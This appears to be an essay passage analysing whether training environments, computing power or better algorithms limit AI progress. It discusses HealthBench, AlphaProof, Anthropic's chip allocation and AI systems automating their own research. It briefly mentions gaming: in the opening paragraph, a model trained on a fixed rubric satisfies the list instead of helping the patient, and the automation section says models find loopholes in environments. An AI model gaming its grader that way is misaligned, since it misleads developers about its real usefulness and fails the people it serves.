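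Some expert work doesn't have to be repeated each time a model attempts a task. OpenAI had more than 260 doctors write criteria for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, and a model can apply those criteria as often as needed. But somebody has to write new criteria for each new kind of question, and a model that trains against a fixed list may learn to satisfy the list instead of helping the patient. Some companies are trying to have models write the criteria too. Kourabi and Patel think this is promising, though AI developers still mostly use human work.

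Another reader of the Redwood Research post asks whether a model that does a month of human work would need an environment that lasts a month. In software it usually wouldn't, because the environment has to last only as long as the agent takes, and an agent may finish a programmer's month of work in a day. Working faster doesn't help when the agent has to wait for results from the real world. An agent that sets prices for a chain of shops might try 10,000 prices at once, but if each trial takes three months, it gets only four rounds of learning a year.

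### Experience, computing or better algorithms

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems will soon have learned most of what they can from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. They say further progress will depend on systems learning from their own experience in environments. Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

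Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world. A health assistant, for instance, might use a person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Experts would then not need to grade each answer.

AlphaProof is strong evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but a proof checker is an unusually convenient environment. It is fast and exact, and adding chips gives the system more practice. A health assistant has to wait for people to sleep before it gets feedback on their sleep, and a step counter can't always tell a walk from a shaken wrist. If Silver and Sutton are right, ordinary use will become the main environment for many skills. Progress would then depend on how many people let an unfinished system learn from them and how long the results take.

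Others expect computing to remain the limit. Kourabi and Patel say that major gains now come from increasing the computing used for RL. They report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. But they also credit the large amounts of data that OpenAI bought for that training. The example shows that RL can drive progress for a long time, but not how much of that progress came from chips and how much from tasks.

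Anthropic's division of its chips is better evidence. Training, research and internal use took at least 52% of its computing in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later, by Tom's Hardware's estimates, although paying customers wanted more. If extra computing added almost nothing to research, as it does at the bottom of the σ = 0.5 column, Anthropic would have done better to sell it. The company evidently believed its research would still benefit from more chips. This is evidence against an extreme shortage of environments, though much of the computing may have gone to pretraining or everyday internal use, which don't require them. Companies can also misjudge what their research needs.

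Computing depends on electricity as well as chips. Anthropic is starting to lease data centres built for it, and Forlini reports that its partners will secure the land and power. A delay in securing either would hold back training, as a shortage of chips would.

Greenblatt argues against expecting a sudden jump in AI progress from better environments. He thinks they already drove a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements are needed just to maintain the existing pace. By his estimate, even an improvement equivalent to four times as much computing power would be worth only about half a year of progress. He counts perhaps two advances in the last 20 years that clearly broke the trend, AlexNet and the first GPT model, neither of which learned by acting in an environment.

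His argument is about the speed of progress, and environments could be essential even if he is right. A developer that stopped improving its environments could fall behind, even if no developer ever gained a large lead by improving them. His argument is also about software agents, whose recent trend is well documented. Robots doing delicate work have no comparable record of steady progress from which to extrapolate.

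Better learning algorithms could relieve the shortages of both environments and chips. With the standard training method, a language model may attempt the same task 64 times before learning from it, whereas a trainee accountant doesn't need to repeat a tax return that often. The method also extracts very little information from each attempt. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. At a pass rate of 2%, it carries about 0.14 bits on average. At $7.50 an attempt, that is more than $50 per bit, even though the model reads error messages and other clues throughout the attempt.

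An algorithm that learned from those clues would need fewer attempts, and so fewer chips. It might also need fewer tasks if it learned something more general from each one. The best methods for Atari games cut practice from 38 days to two hours, but they still needed the game and its score. A better algorithm could learn much more from a small number of environments, but it would remove the need for purpose-built ones only if it could learn safely from ordinary use.

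### If AI systems do the research

The balance could change once AI systems do much of the research themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, according to Kourabi and Patel. These are plans, and a company selling shares has reason to present ambitious ones.

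AI systems can already write environments, find loopholes in them and try out learning algorithms. When they do this work, computing replaces some of the engineers' labor, so developers can turn computing into environments more easily. This would raise σ, the elasticity of substitution in the production function, for software tasks, and chips would matter more.

Greenblatt expects this loop to speed up gradually, because AI systems will help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone. In September 2025 he guessed that engineers need a few days to build a new class of good environments, and that AI systems were about three years from reliably doing such work mostly by themselves. A reader of the Redwood Research post objects that automatic construction of environments looks like a plausible route to self-improving AI and deserves more weight.

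Automation has advanced since then for both software environments and robot-training scenes. But producing them faster won't help much if checking doesn't keep up, as Anthropic found in the spring of 2026. AI systems can do some of the checking, but a system that misses a loophole when it writes a task may miss it again when it reviews the task.

Physical trials put a harder limit on the loop. Suppose a software project takes 90 days of design and programming and 10 days of training runs. AI systems that did the design and programming instantly would cut the project from 100 days to 10. Suppose a robotics project takes 40 days of design and programming and 60 days of physical trials. The same AI systems would cut it only from 100 days to 60, because physical events, such as a towel falling, take just as long when an AI system designs the experiment.

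The AI systems could still reduce the number of trials. If they found a method that needed a tenth as many, the robotics project would take six days. They could also choose more informative experiments and run more robots at once, although somebody has to build those robots, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Automated research would therefore help robotics most by finding methods that need fewer trials, and its effect on tasks with slow outcomes would depend almost entirely on such methods.

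### What would tell the explanations apart?

The most direct test would train the same model four times: once as a baseline, once with ten times the computing power, once with ten times the environments and once with both. If more computing power helped little alone but a lot when combined with more environments, the lack of environments would be the limit. If computing power alone did nearly as well as both, more environments would add little. A large developer could run a small version of this test, and should repeat it with different kinds of task, because a result for coding is weak evidence about robots or contract law.

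Differences between skills offer another clue. A model learns all its skills on the same chips, so a general shortage of computing should slow progress on all of them. If models keep improving quickly at work that a program can grade and slowly at work that takes an expert or a long wait to grade, environments are the more likely explanation, though some skills may just be harder to learn. The evidence would be stronger if a skill that had been improving slowly began to improve faster soon after someone built a good grader for it, with no unusual increase in computing.

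If developers with fewer chips regularly caught up after buying the environments that leading companies use, environments would look more important than chips. Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased environments played a large part in the gains of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But developers may also catch up by copying algorithms or learning from the leaders' models, so a convincing case would need to rule out those explanations.

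Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX may provide a test in 2027 of whether environments or chips are the tighter limit. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects full capacity in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month, and can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March. If Anthropic keeps the chips and uses them mainly for RL, it probably has enough tasks to make them worthwhile. If it uses most of them to serve customers while paying sharply higher prices for environments, a shortage of tasks is more likely. Cancelling would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might have found cheaper chips.

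The clearest sign that progress depends on better algorithms would be a system that learns an unfamiliar job from a few days of ordinary work, without a purpose-built environment or a large increase in computing. A widening gap between software and robotics would point to physical trials as the limit. If automated research made coding agents improve several times faster while robots still learned delicate tasks at the old pace, something other than a shortage of chips or slow programming would be holding robotics back.
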